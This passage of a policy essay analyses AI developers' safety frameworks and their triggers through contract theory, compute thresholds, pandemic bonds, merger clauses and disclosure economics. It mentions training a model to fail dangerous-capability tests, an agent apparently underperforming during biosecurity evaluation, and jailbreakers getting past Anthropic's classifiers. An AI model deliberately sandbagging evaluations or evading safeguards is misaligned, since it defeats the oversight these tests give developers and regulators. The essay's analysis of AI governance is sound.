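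Google DeepMind kept the same kind of promise when it matched security safeguards to particular capabilities in the February 2025 version of its framework. But it presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Google DeepMind's caveat and OpenAI's escape clause both tie a developer's duties to its rivals' behavior. OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards after a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. Meta's February 2025 framework has a similar effect without a separate clause. Meta promised to stop development at its highest risk level, but a model reaches that level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the listed catastrophes. If a rival's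 model could already do the same, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable that catastrophe.

Anthropic has gone furthest in spelling out when competitors matter. An appendix to version 3.4 lists three situations:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
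- If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Suppose Anthropic has two close rivals, one careful and one careless. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second does not apply because the careless rival can't make a strong safety argument. That leaves the third, which does not require a delay. So the promises to delay cover a race that Anthropic is clearly winning and a race in which everyone behaves well, but not the ordinary case of a close race in which some developers are careful and others are not.

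The standard of proof has the same tendency. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. In June 2026 the writer of Tech Trenches described an earlier Anthropic pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same, as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

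The policy does place a check on arguments from competition. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on its models adding little to the danger that others already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report along with the two executives. Anthropic must also publish its assessment of its competitors and its efforts to persuade governments to act. The trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission, elects a majority of the board. But Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that the founders' special share would give them 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz read the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

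### The dispute over version 3.0

These clauses replaced a simpler promise, made in 2023, that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, which Version 3.0 removed in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), named three obstacles: ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It conceded in the policy itself that this situation "has not yet arisen".

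Anthropic pointed out that it could instead have kept the old structure and defined the fourth and fifth safety levels so loosely that it would comply without effort. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and said it preferred to change the text openly before it reached those levels. This counts in its favor, because the public can at least see an amendment but may never learn of a generous reading of a vague requirement.

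Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after his work on if-then commitments, pushed for the change and led the drafting. In a personal post on the day of the release, he argued that earlier versions had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not follow. Many people still saw those versions as a binding promise to pause alone, and he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He also thought that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, and that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

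Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing in advance that it would not keep its old commitments, but maintained that it had broken promises people had relied on. He thought this would make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another's commitments when they tried to coordinate.

The disagreement is partly about what a pledge is for. Karnofsky treats it as a tool for making a company work harder on safety, and a target that nobody can reach is a bad tool for that. For Mowshowitz, a pledge gives other people a reason to act differently. Employees may have joined Anthropic, and officials may have held back from regulating, because they believed its pledge. If so, Anthropic had already benefited from the promise when it withdrew it, like the plant's owner if he refuses to pay after the mine has treated the coal. The reservation in the earlier text weakens this complaint but does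 not remove it, since Karnofsky himself granted that the wording had misled people.

Contract theory supports part of Karnofsky's case. When a trigger requires a pause that may cost billions, the people who interpret the evidence are under great pressure to find that the trigger has not been met. Without the pause, they can more easily be candid. Anthropic's November determination fits this pattern, since it declared a threshold met nine months after removing the pause, although the legal pressure of a prospectus could also explain this. But a candid finding then no longer compels the developer to do anything, so the same amendment may make its reports more informative and its pledge less protective.

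Investors evidently did not regard the absence of Anthropic's old promise as disqualifying. The company reached a market value of $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). It might have been worth more had it kept the promise. Employees seem to have had more influence than investors. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and Amodei responded with a plan for slowing development and placing independent evaluators inside the labs.

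At the listing, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". The condition is the company's own confidence, which nobody else can observe, let alone prove.

### Pledges that changed what developers did

The best-documented success is also Anthropic's. Its 2023 policy required strong measures against misuse, so the company built classifiers, separate models that screen users' questions and the answers they receive. It activated them as a precaution in May 2025, along with the rest of the ASL-3 safeguards. According to the company, the policy made these safeguards a condition of launching a model, which gave several teams a reason to finish them.

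The evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its policy worked, and nobody can observe what it would have built without the policy. OpenAI and others later adopted similar classifiers for biology. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its example spread, but it could equally mean that developers have their own reasons to block such requests, and that Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway. Anthropic's report of hurried hiring is more persuasive, since a company rushing to meet a requirement would probably have chosen a slower pace.

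Anthropic also kept a smaller promise. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it said it would write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not have to rely on its increasingly subjective judgment about the AI research threshold. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Outsiders could check that the report existed, even though the meaning of "clearly" was open to argument.

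Developers made some of their largest sacrifices for safety without a pledge that required them. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If his account is accurate, this was a far larger sacrifice than the six-week delay that followed the listing. It also shows that a developer may act carefully after dropping a promise to do so, as Anthropic had in February. But the public learned of the sacrifice only months later, from the company itself, and no rule would have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model in March.

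Anthropic described the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable. It withdrew its promise for the higher levels, which it thought might be impossible to reach alone.

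## Precise triggers and broad standards

Outsiders could tell that xAI had missed a dated promise, but nobody could show in the same way that a developer had misread "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Drafters could therefore write triggers as dates and numbers, although a number fixed in advance also applies to cases they did not foresee.

In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, Battigalli and Maggi (2002) trace both discretion and rigidity to the cost of describing duties and circumstances in a contract. A contract leaves discretion if it doesn't specify the parties' duties in enough detail, and it is rigid if those duties don't depend enough on circumstances.

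A later paper, *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008), uses the example of an airport guard who should search a passenger's bag only if it is red. The guard always prefers to do the opposite of what the employer wants, so a contract that doesn't specify what to do achieves nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing "search the bag" costs 1 and describing which bags costs another 2. The table shows the gain after writing costs.

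| Case | "Search red bags" | "Search every bag" | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct decision is worth 10, and 90 percent of bags are red | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| A correct decision is worth 10, and half the bags are red | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| A correct decision is worth 0.5, and 90 percent of bags are red | −2.5 | −0.55 | 0 |

Rigidity is best when circumstances rarely vary, and discretion is best when little is at stake. When the stakes are high and circumstances vary, it is better to write out the condition. Dangerous AI models involve both high stakes and varying circumstances, so the theory seems to support a clause such as "pause if the model gives a novice serious help toward a weapon".

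That clause is easy to write, but Battigalli and Maggi assume that a court can verify every event and action a contract describes. An AI trigger breaks this assumption. Its drafter must choose between a condition that matches the danger but that nobody can prove and one that outsiders can prove but that matches the danger only loosely.

In the 2008 model, the parties sometimes start with a simple clause and add conditions later, as buyers and sellers of natural gas in the United States did. Anthropic did the opposite in October 2024, when it replaced several specific terms in its policy with general ones. This may be because the employer in the model wants the clause and helps to pay for it, whereas a developer writing its own pledge has no counterparty asking for more detail.

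Lawmakers face a similar choice between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a law that gets its content before people act and a standard as one that gets its content afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. The rule takes more work to make, because officials must work out a safe speed in advance, but the standard is harder to apply, because every driver has to guess what it requires and a judge has to decide each disputed case. Rules are therefore better when the same question comes up thousands of times. Developers release few frontier models, and each differs from the last, so this reasoning favors a standard if there is a judge to apply it.

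Kaplow also separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters like, so the common complaint that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct applies to simple rules, not to all rules. By this argument, a threshold based only on training compute fits badly because it is simple. Lawmakers could add conditions about training data or test scores, but they would have to choose them in advance, and developers could dispute how each one is defined.

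### Training compute as a legal trigger

The European Union and California both use training compute, an easily checked proxy for danger, as a trigger.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
| What it triggers | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
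| Who can check | The Commission can demand documents and test the model itself | The state mostly relies on the developer's own figure unless it investigates |

Neither law requires a pause when a model crosses the threshold. Crossing it brings duties to test, report and protect.

An auditor can estimate the computing power used to train a model by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the time they ran. If 100,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The speed is partly an estimate, since chips spend some time waiting for data, but an error of 20 percent matters only for a model close to the threshold. The total also depends on what is counted. The Commission's 2025 guidelines include the computing power that a developer uses to generate artificial training data, which it might otherwise have left out.

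The connection between compute and danger weakens as methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today will take a tenth of that in about 27 months, so a developer could match today's model at California's threshold with one at the European threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

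Growing budgets cause the opposite problem. By mid-2025, the research institute Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models that it believed were trained with over 10²⁵ operations, many of them unremarkable by then. The same threshold can thus catch ordinary models while missing efficient dangerous ones. The Commission can change the European figure without a new act of parliament. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them.

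### Waiting periods

A waiting period is precise in a different way, because it limits how a developer uses a model without measuring the model. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help build later ones applies to "each model that advances the frontier".

Amodei (2026) proposed speed limits of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as one of five principles for legislation. He suggested an initial legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, that is at least four times as long as Anthropic's own wait, which the company may extend.

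The wait applies without anyone having to prove that a model is dangerous. It resembles the minimum review in the earlier numerical example. Anyone with access to the company's computing records could in principle count the days.

But only the number of days is precise. Amodei's legal version would cover a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic's covers one that "advances the frontier", which could mean the company's own frontier or the whole industry's. If an agency read "significantly greater" as a gain of 10 points on some index of ability, a developer could release three models in a row, each 8 points better than the last, and gain 24 points without waiting. The starting date is also uncertain, because developers often keep training a model after its main training run and can use unfinished versions in the meantime.

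Under the exemption for safety work, Anthropic may immediately use a new model for alignment, security and safety research. Tech Trenches objected that the company itself decides which research qualifies as safety work rather than capabilities work. A better method for making a model follow instructions could count as either. Tech Trenches also found no statement that anybody checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model, although Amodei wrote that an evaluator could judge the exemption.

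The effect of a wait depends partly on these readings. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants much slower AI development. The group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. It generously assumed that the wait would cover every incremental improvement, which the phrase "significantly greater" would not require. For a 14-day wait, it estimates delays of two and four weeks respectively. The model is speculative, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain.

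The same group estimated that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. It prefers caps on the computing power companies use for AI research, which it argues would slow progress more directly. A cap can also be stated as a number, but someone would again have to decide which computing counts as research.

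### Pandemic bonds and basis risk

Using a proxy as a trigger creates basis risk, the chance that the trigger fires when the danger is absent or fails to fire when it is present. The term comes from finance, where the World Bank's pandemic bonds became a well-known example.

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts called swaps. The riskier bonds paid more than 11 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. In return, investors would lose some or all of their money if an epidemic met certain conditions, and the money would go to poor countries. The designers chose conditions that an outside firm, AIR Worldwide, could check using the World Health Organization's figures. For a coronavirus, the main ones were that 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, confirmed deaths had reached a set number, more than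 20 people had died in each of at least two countries, and cases were still growing in the developing countries covered by the bonds.

The conditions failed in their first serious test. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but only a handful died in neighboring Uganda. Since no second country reached 20 deaths, the bonds paid nothing. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds were designed to fail in an outbreak like this.

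The bonds paid out for Covid-19, but late. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but the 12-week condition alone ruled out a payment before the last week of March. On 17 April, AIR Worldwide confirmed that the conditions had been met on 31 March, when the organization had counted more than 36,000 deaths worldwide. The payout was $195.84 million, the most the scheme allowed for a coronavirus, or an average of about $3 million for each of 64 countries. The World Bank later dropped its plan for a second issue.

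The bonds' triggers were precise and verifiable, so nobody could seriously dispute whether they had been met. Yet the bonds paid nothing for one deadly epidemic and paid late for another. Strict conditions made the cover cheaper by making payment rarer, but the countries needed the money early, before there were enough deaths to prove the need. AI triggers based on reported harm have the same weakness.

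A compute threshold can miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 40 models in a year and 6 of them are dangerous. A threshold at 10²⁶ operations catches 12 models, 4 of them dangerous, so it misses 2 dangerous models and catches 8 harmless ones. A threshold at 10²⁵ catches all 6 dangerous models but also 23 harmless ones.

| Action when the trigger fires | Cost per harmless model caught | Total cost at 10²⁶ | Total cost at 10²⁵ |
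|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | 1 | 108 | 23 |
| A long pause | 20 | 260 | 460 |

If the trigger only leads to extra testing, the lower threshold is much better, because false alarms do little harm. If it leads to a pause, false alarms do more harm than the lower threshold prevents. Proxy triggers therefore suit inexpensive duties, such as the testing and reporting that the European and Californian laws require, but they are a poor basis for the pauses that safety frameworks were supposed to guarantee.

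A proxy closer to the danger would reduce both kinds of error. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders singled out perplexity as an important tool for monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with a lower figure meaning better prediction. Because it measures the finished model rather than the computing used to train it, better training methods would not make it obsolete as they do a compute threshold. But good prediction in general does not show that a model can teach someone to grow a virus. A law would also have to specify the test text, since a developer could otherwise get a worse score by choosing harder material. OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, but gave no number for any threshold.

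### Why merger lawyers choose vague words

Companies with expert lawyers and billions of dollars at stake often choose a vague trigger. Months can pass between the signing of a merger agreement and payment, so most agreements let the buyer withdraw if the other company suffers a "material adverse change". They usually do not specify how large a loss is material, but they do list exceptions, such as a general recession, for which the buyer bears the risk.

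Drafting costs are one explanation. Scott and Triantis describe a trade-off between the cost of writing a term and the cost of litigating it. Suppose lawyers would charge $200,000 to negotiate a precise definition, while a vague one would lead to a $1 million lawsuit 5 percent of the time. The vague term would then cost $50,000 on average, saving $150,000. The court also has an advantage over the drafters because it knows what happened to the company.

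Corrao and colleagues find that even tiny drafting costs make it best for a contract to distinguish only a few situations and permit many actions within each, as AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* explains. The cost of proving a breach, however large, does not have this effect. If this result extends to AI, making breaches easier to prove would not by itself lead developers to write more finely graded safety levels, but it would help outsiders enforce the few levels that developers had written.

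Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, went further, arguing that the cost of litigation can itself be useful. Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay $500 million for a company, and a lawsuit to escape the deal would cost the buyer $15 million. If the company loses a tenth of its value, the buyer would save $50 million by winning but might have only a 10 percent chance. The expected saving is $5 million, so the buyer does not sue. If the company loses half its value and the buyer's chance of winning is 70 percent, the expected saving is $175 million, so the buyer sues. The expense discourages buyers who merely regret the price without keeping serious cases out of court.

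If a precise clause let the buyer withdraw whenever annual earnings fell by 10 percent, the seller could cut research spending to keep the fall at 9 percent, leaving the buyer with a weaker company. Under a vague clause, the seller is better off protecting the whole business, because it cannot know which figures a judge will look at.

These benefits depend on a credible threat of a lawsuit. A member of the public who suspects that a developer has misread its trigger has no contract to sue on, so the cost of litigation stops strong complaints as well as weak ones.

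### A vague trigger that a court enforced

For years, buyers who relied on these clauses lost in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In 2001 a judge there ordered the meat producer Tyson to complete its purchase of a rival, IBP, despite a sharp fall in IBP's earnings. The decisions gradually defined the phrase to mean a severe decline lasting years rather than months, and the buyer had to prove it.

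In April 2017 the healthcare company Fresenius agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization then fell by more than half in 2017, and its operating income turned negative. The agreement gave Fresenius reasonable access to Akorn's records and premises, and Fresenius's investigators found serious reliability problems in the data Akorn used to show regulators that its drugs met the required standards. Fresenius terminated the deal in April 2018, and Akorn sued to enforce it.

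The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for Fresenius on 1 October 2018, after a five-day trial, in a 246-page opinion. It found that Akorn's loss of business was material and likely to last. It also found that Akorn's regulatory problems were a second breach, and estimated that fixing them would cost about $900 million, or 21 percent of Akorn's value under the deal. The state's supreme court upheld the result in December. Lawyers generally regard the case as the first in which a Delaware court let a buyer out of a merger because of a material adverse change.

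The judge could do this because both companies had to hand over internal documents, witnesses testified under oath, and earlier cases gave him a standard to apply. Fresenius also had a lot of money at stake and the right to defend itself in court. A vague trigger can therefore bind a company if a capable adjudicator has access to the evidence and somebody with a strong interest brings the case, but most AI pledges meet none of these conditions.

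A court can also rule on an event the drafters never described. In a 2020 case about the sale of 15 luxury hotels, the buyer claimed that the pandemic was a material adverse effect. The agreement did not mention pandemics, but the same Delaware court decided they came under the exception for "calamities". The buyer won anyway because the seller had broken a promise to run the hotels in the ordinary way. The pandemic bonds, by contrast, gave nobody the authority to decide that an Ebola outbreak with 2,200 deaths was serious enough for a payout.

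Akorn was easier to decide than most AI disputes would be. Its accounts showed exactly how far earnings had fallen, and the judge only had to decide whether the fall was large enough and would last. A judge applying "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to the 2025 laboratory trial would also have to deal with noisy results. An adjudicator can settle what vague wording means and, with enough access, uncover private information, but cannot supply facts that nobody knows. The Delaware cases suggest that a court in this position would act only on extreme evidence, much as outsiders in the numerical model of a pledge act only above the disputed band.

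A vague trigger can also work without a judge, as it did when OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level and when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. But in both cases the response was manageable for the company, and nobody could have required it to reach the same conclusion if the response had been more burdensome.

Creating an adjudicator by law does not end the argument about judgment either. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models through a well-defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that contested judgment calls can be avoided, because no one can yet measure the risks well. He would still rather the government made those calls than the companies.

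### Gaming a precise test

The main objection to precise triggers is that developers can plan around them. Suppose a developer plans to use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would bring its model under California's law. It could stop at 0.99 × 10²⁶ and avoid the law's duties while losing about a sixth of its training compute. If better methods triple the value of a given amount of compute each year, as in Anthropic's example, the developer would make up the loss in about nine weeks. A vague standard gives less reason to cut back, because the developer can't know exactly where to stop.

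A company can also pass a precise test while defeating its purpose. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test ran. The limits were exact and the laboratory results met them, but the cars emitted far more on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. A developer that knows which biology questions determine whether its trigger is met could similarly train a model to fail those questions while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact. Testers could keep the questions secret or change them, but this would make the trigger less predictable.

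The strength of this objection depends on who applies the standard. A precise test is easier to game than a standard that a court applies. The difference is smaller when the developer applies the standard itself, because a developer that can interpret "meaningful" in its own favor does not need to train a model to fail or stop a run early. Gaming a test also takes effort and leaves evidence, such as a training run that ends just below a legal limit, whereas a convenient interpretation may be recorded only in meeting minutes.

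Some proxies are harder to game than others. A developer would sacrifice a lot by cutting compute by a large factor, since developers want compute for its own sake. A test score is easy to lower, and the label "safety research" takes almost no effort to apply. Precise triggers are most reliable when a developer would have to give up something valuable to avoid them.

The European law limits gaming by combining a compute threshold with the Commission's judgment. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above the threshold, so a developer that stops just short may come under the rules anyway. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

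## Triggers that make the developer prove safety

Under the European law, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold has to supply the evidence if it wants an exemption. A safety framework can place the burden of proof in the same way. The usual pledge is to pause if somebody shows that a model is dangerous, whereas a rule-out trigger requires the developer to pause until it has shown that the danger is absent.

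The two kinds of pledge differ when nobody knows whether the system is safe. Suppose a couple pays a builder in full and can reclaim the money if they prove that the wiring is dangerous. Once the walls are closed, they probably can't prove it, and the builder keeps the money. If they instead hold back the last payment until he produces an electrician's certificate, he doesn't get that payment until somebody has checked the wires.

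When a test result is ambiguous, a developer that pledged to pause if tests show danger can continue, but a developer under a rule-out trigger must stop. The rule-out trigger therefore puts the burden of doubt on the developer, which is best able to reduce that doubt because it has the model and the test records.

### Why silence looks like bad news

Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explain why an informed party may have to reveal what it knows. Both consider a seller who can prove a product's quality or stay silent, but cannot lie.

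Suppose a test grades a model's danger from 1 (lowest) to 5, with every grade equally likely. A regulator imposes restrictions in proportion to the danger it expects. The developer may publish the test record, which it cannot forge, or publish nothing. If no developer published, the regulator would assume the average grade, 3, so developers with a 1 or a 2 would do better to publish. The regulator would then know that silence meant a 3, 4 or 5 and would assume 4, so developers with a 3 would publish too. Silence would then mean a 4 or a 5, and the regulator would assume 4.5, so developers with a 4 would also publish. Only developers with a 5 would stay silent, and the regulator would infer their grade from their silence.

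Crawford and Sobel's sender could not make exact figures believable, because anyone can state a figure. The developer in this example can, because it shows a record it could not have invented. An AI developer can prove what its model scored, but proving that the model is harmless is much harder. By Corrao and colleagues' test, a low score proves that a model is harmless only if a dangerous model could not have scored as low.

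The argument also requires someone to react when a company discloses nothing. In Grossman's model, buyers pay less for a product if the seller says nothing about its quality, but most customers of an AI company never read its safety reports. A rule-out trigger does not depend on customers reading them, because under the pledge any danger the developer has not ruled out counts as present.

### Tests that nobody ran

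Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) found a gap in the argument. If outsiders cannot tell whether the informed party has any evidence, a party with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

Suppose half of all developers never ran the test, and the regulator doesn't know which half. Untested models have an average danger of 3. Developers with a grade of 1, 2 or 3 still publish, but those with a 4 or a 5 keep quiet, so the regulator can't tell them from untested developers. It assumes a danger of about 3.4 for every silent developer, which is too lenient for models with a 4 or a 5 and slightly too harsh for the average untested model. If only a tenth of developers had not run the test, the regulator would assume about 4.3, and only those with a 5 would hide their result.

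In Dye's model, a lack of evidence is a matter of luck, but an AI developer chooses which tests to run. A developer that fears a bad result can skip the test and truthfully say it has no evidence of danger. Tests can also make a system look safer than it is. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio on ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks with many steps. During part of the testing, the agent apparently stopped making long chains of searches and answered after about 15 seconds of reasoning, so on those questions it scored below o3, an older model.

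A developer that has promised to pause only if danger is shown benefits when a test is skipped or doesn't work. It should not benefit under a rule-out trigger, which requires it to show that the danger is absent, but outsiders can hold it to this only if they know which tests it should have run. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, readers no longer had a list they could use to look for gaps.

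### What the stricter trigger catches and what it delays

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers build 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The evidence indicates that each model's risk is clearly low, ambiguous or clearly high.

| Evidence of danger | Dangerous models | Safe models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly low | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Ambiguous | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| Clearly high | 3 | 5 | 8 |
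| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If developers stop only the models whose evidence is clearly high, they stop 8 models and catch 3 of the 10 dangerous ones. If they stop every model whose evidence is not clearly low, they stop 49, catching 9 of the dangerous models but delaying 40 safe ones.

The stricter rule thus catches 6 more dangerous models and delays 35 more safe ones. It is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about six times as much harm as delaying a safe one (35 ÷ 6 ≈ 5.8). This ratio rises as dangerous models become rarer. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous and the tests worked equally well, it would be about 64. A company that makes many small models would therefore do better to apply a rule-out trigger only to its most capable ones, and a compute threshold could help select them.

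The two rules also give developers different incentives to improve their tests. A perfect test would identify all 10 dangerous models and clear the other 90. If developers stop only models they have shown to be dangerous, a perfect test raises the number they stop from 8 to 10, so they would be paying to release fewer models. Under a rule-out trigger, it cuts the number from 49 to 10, which gives developers that want to release models a commercial reason to find out which ones are dangerous.

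### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy has contained a rule-out trigger of this kind. As Anthropic described it in May 2025, the policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The threshold was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic scientific education.

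Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company applied it. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3 safeguards. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the substitute tasks, including tasks on acquiring a virus, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards and activated them. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model tested in the same period, improved less and did not approach the threshold.

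The case is weaker evidence for rule-out triggers than it looks. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model at this level, whether or not it found the protection necessary. It wanted to be ready before the requirement applied and to start correcting mistakes early. It also called the step a precaution that its policy allowed, although read literally, the policy required the step as soon as Anthropic could not establish that the model was far enough below the threshold.

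Activating the protections cost Anthropic money and inconvenienced some customers, but no delay was reported. The classifiers that screen conversations required what the company called a moderate amount of additional computing. They also sometimes blocked legitimate questions, so Anthropic created a vetting process for trusted users who needed exemptions. It introduced more than 100 security controls, and about 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the lower end of the 5 to 10 percent that the standard expected. Anthropic kept the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

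### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, while stating that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

The evidence was mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, against an average of 1.5 for o3. It did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about virology problems. It scored higher than they did at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median expert. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students who had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set back a semi-experienced person by months, and they concluded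 that beginners would still need practical skills.

OpenAI's main argument was that several recent improvements could together push a model past the threshold, even if each looked minor by itself. Its previous models had already been close. A developer that asks only whether the latest improvement proves the model dangerous could make many such improvements without ever stopping.

Fortune (2025) reported that the classification triggered safeguards, including refusals of suspicious requests and a system that flagged others for expert review. OpenAI did not say what they cost. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision in NTI's *Risky Business* as a model for other developers. A more critical post, *ChatGPT Agent*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls that the High level requires, and that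 such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". The precautionary classification had settled the dispute about the trigger but not the one about the safeguards.

The exception soon became routine. OpenAI classified the reasoning version of GPT-5 in the same way and in almost the same words. In December 2025, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg brief, that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High cybersecurity risk. Its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, was the first launch it treated as High in that field, again as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level of risk followed in March.

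The disruption was much greater at the next level up. OpenAI had determined only that Astra models "may have" Critical cybersecurity abilities, but it kept a significant number of training runs and tests paused until it could move them to safer systems. It moved safety research first.

### Safety cases and who accepts them

A developer can answer a rule-out trigger with a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that industries where failures can be catastrophic used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them.

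The offshore oil industry is an example. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. British regulations of 1992 then made it illegal to run a platform unless the Health and Safety Executive, a government regulator, had accepted the operator's safety case. The operator has to find the hazards and explain how it controls them well enough to convince the regulator.

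Anthropic wrote something close to a safety case for its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reasons in roughly these steps:

1. The most worrying attackers lack expertise and would need detailed advice from a model dozens of times, over weeks or months.
2. To get it, they would need a universal jailbreak.
3. Such jailbreaks are hard to find. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and their average was 50.
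4. If somebody does find one, monitoring and rewards for reporting flaws should bring it to light, and Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers within ten days.

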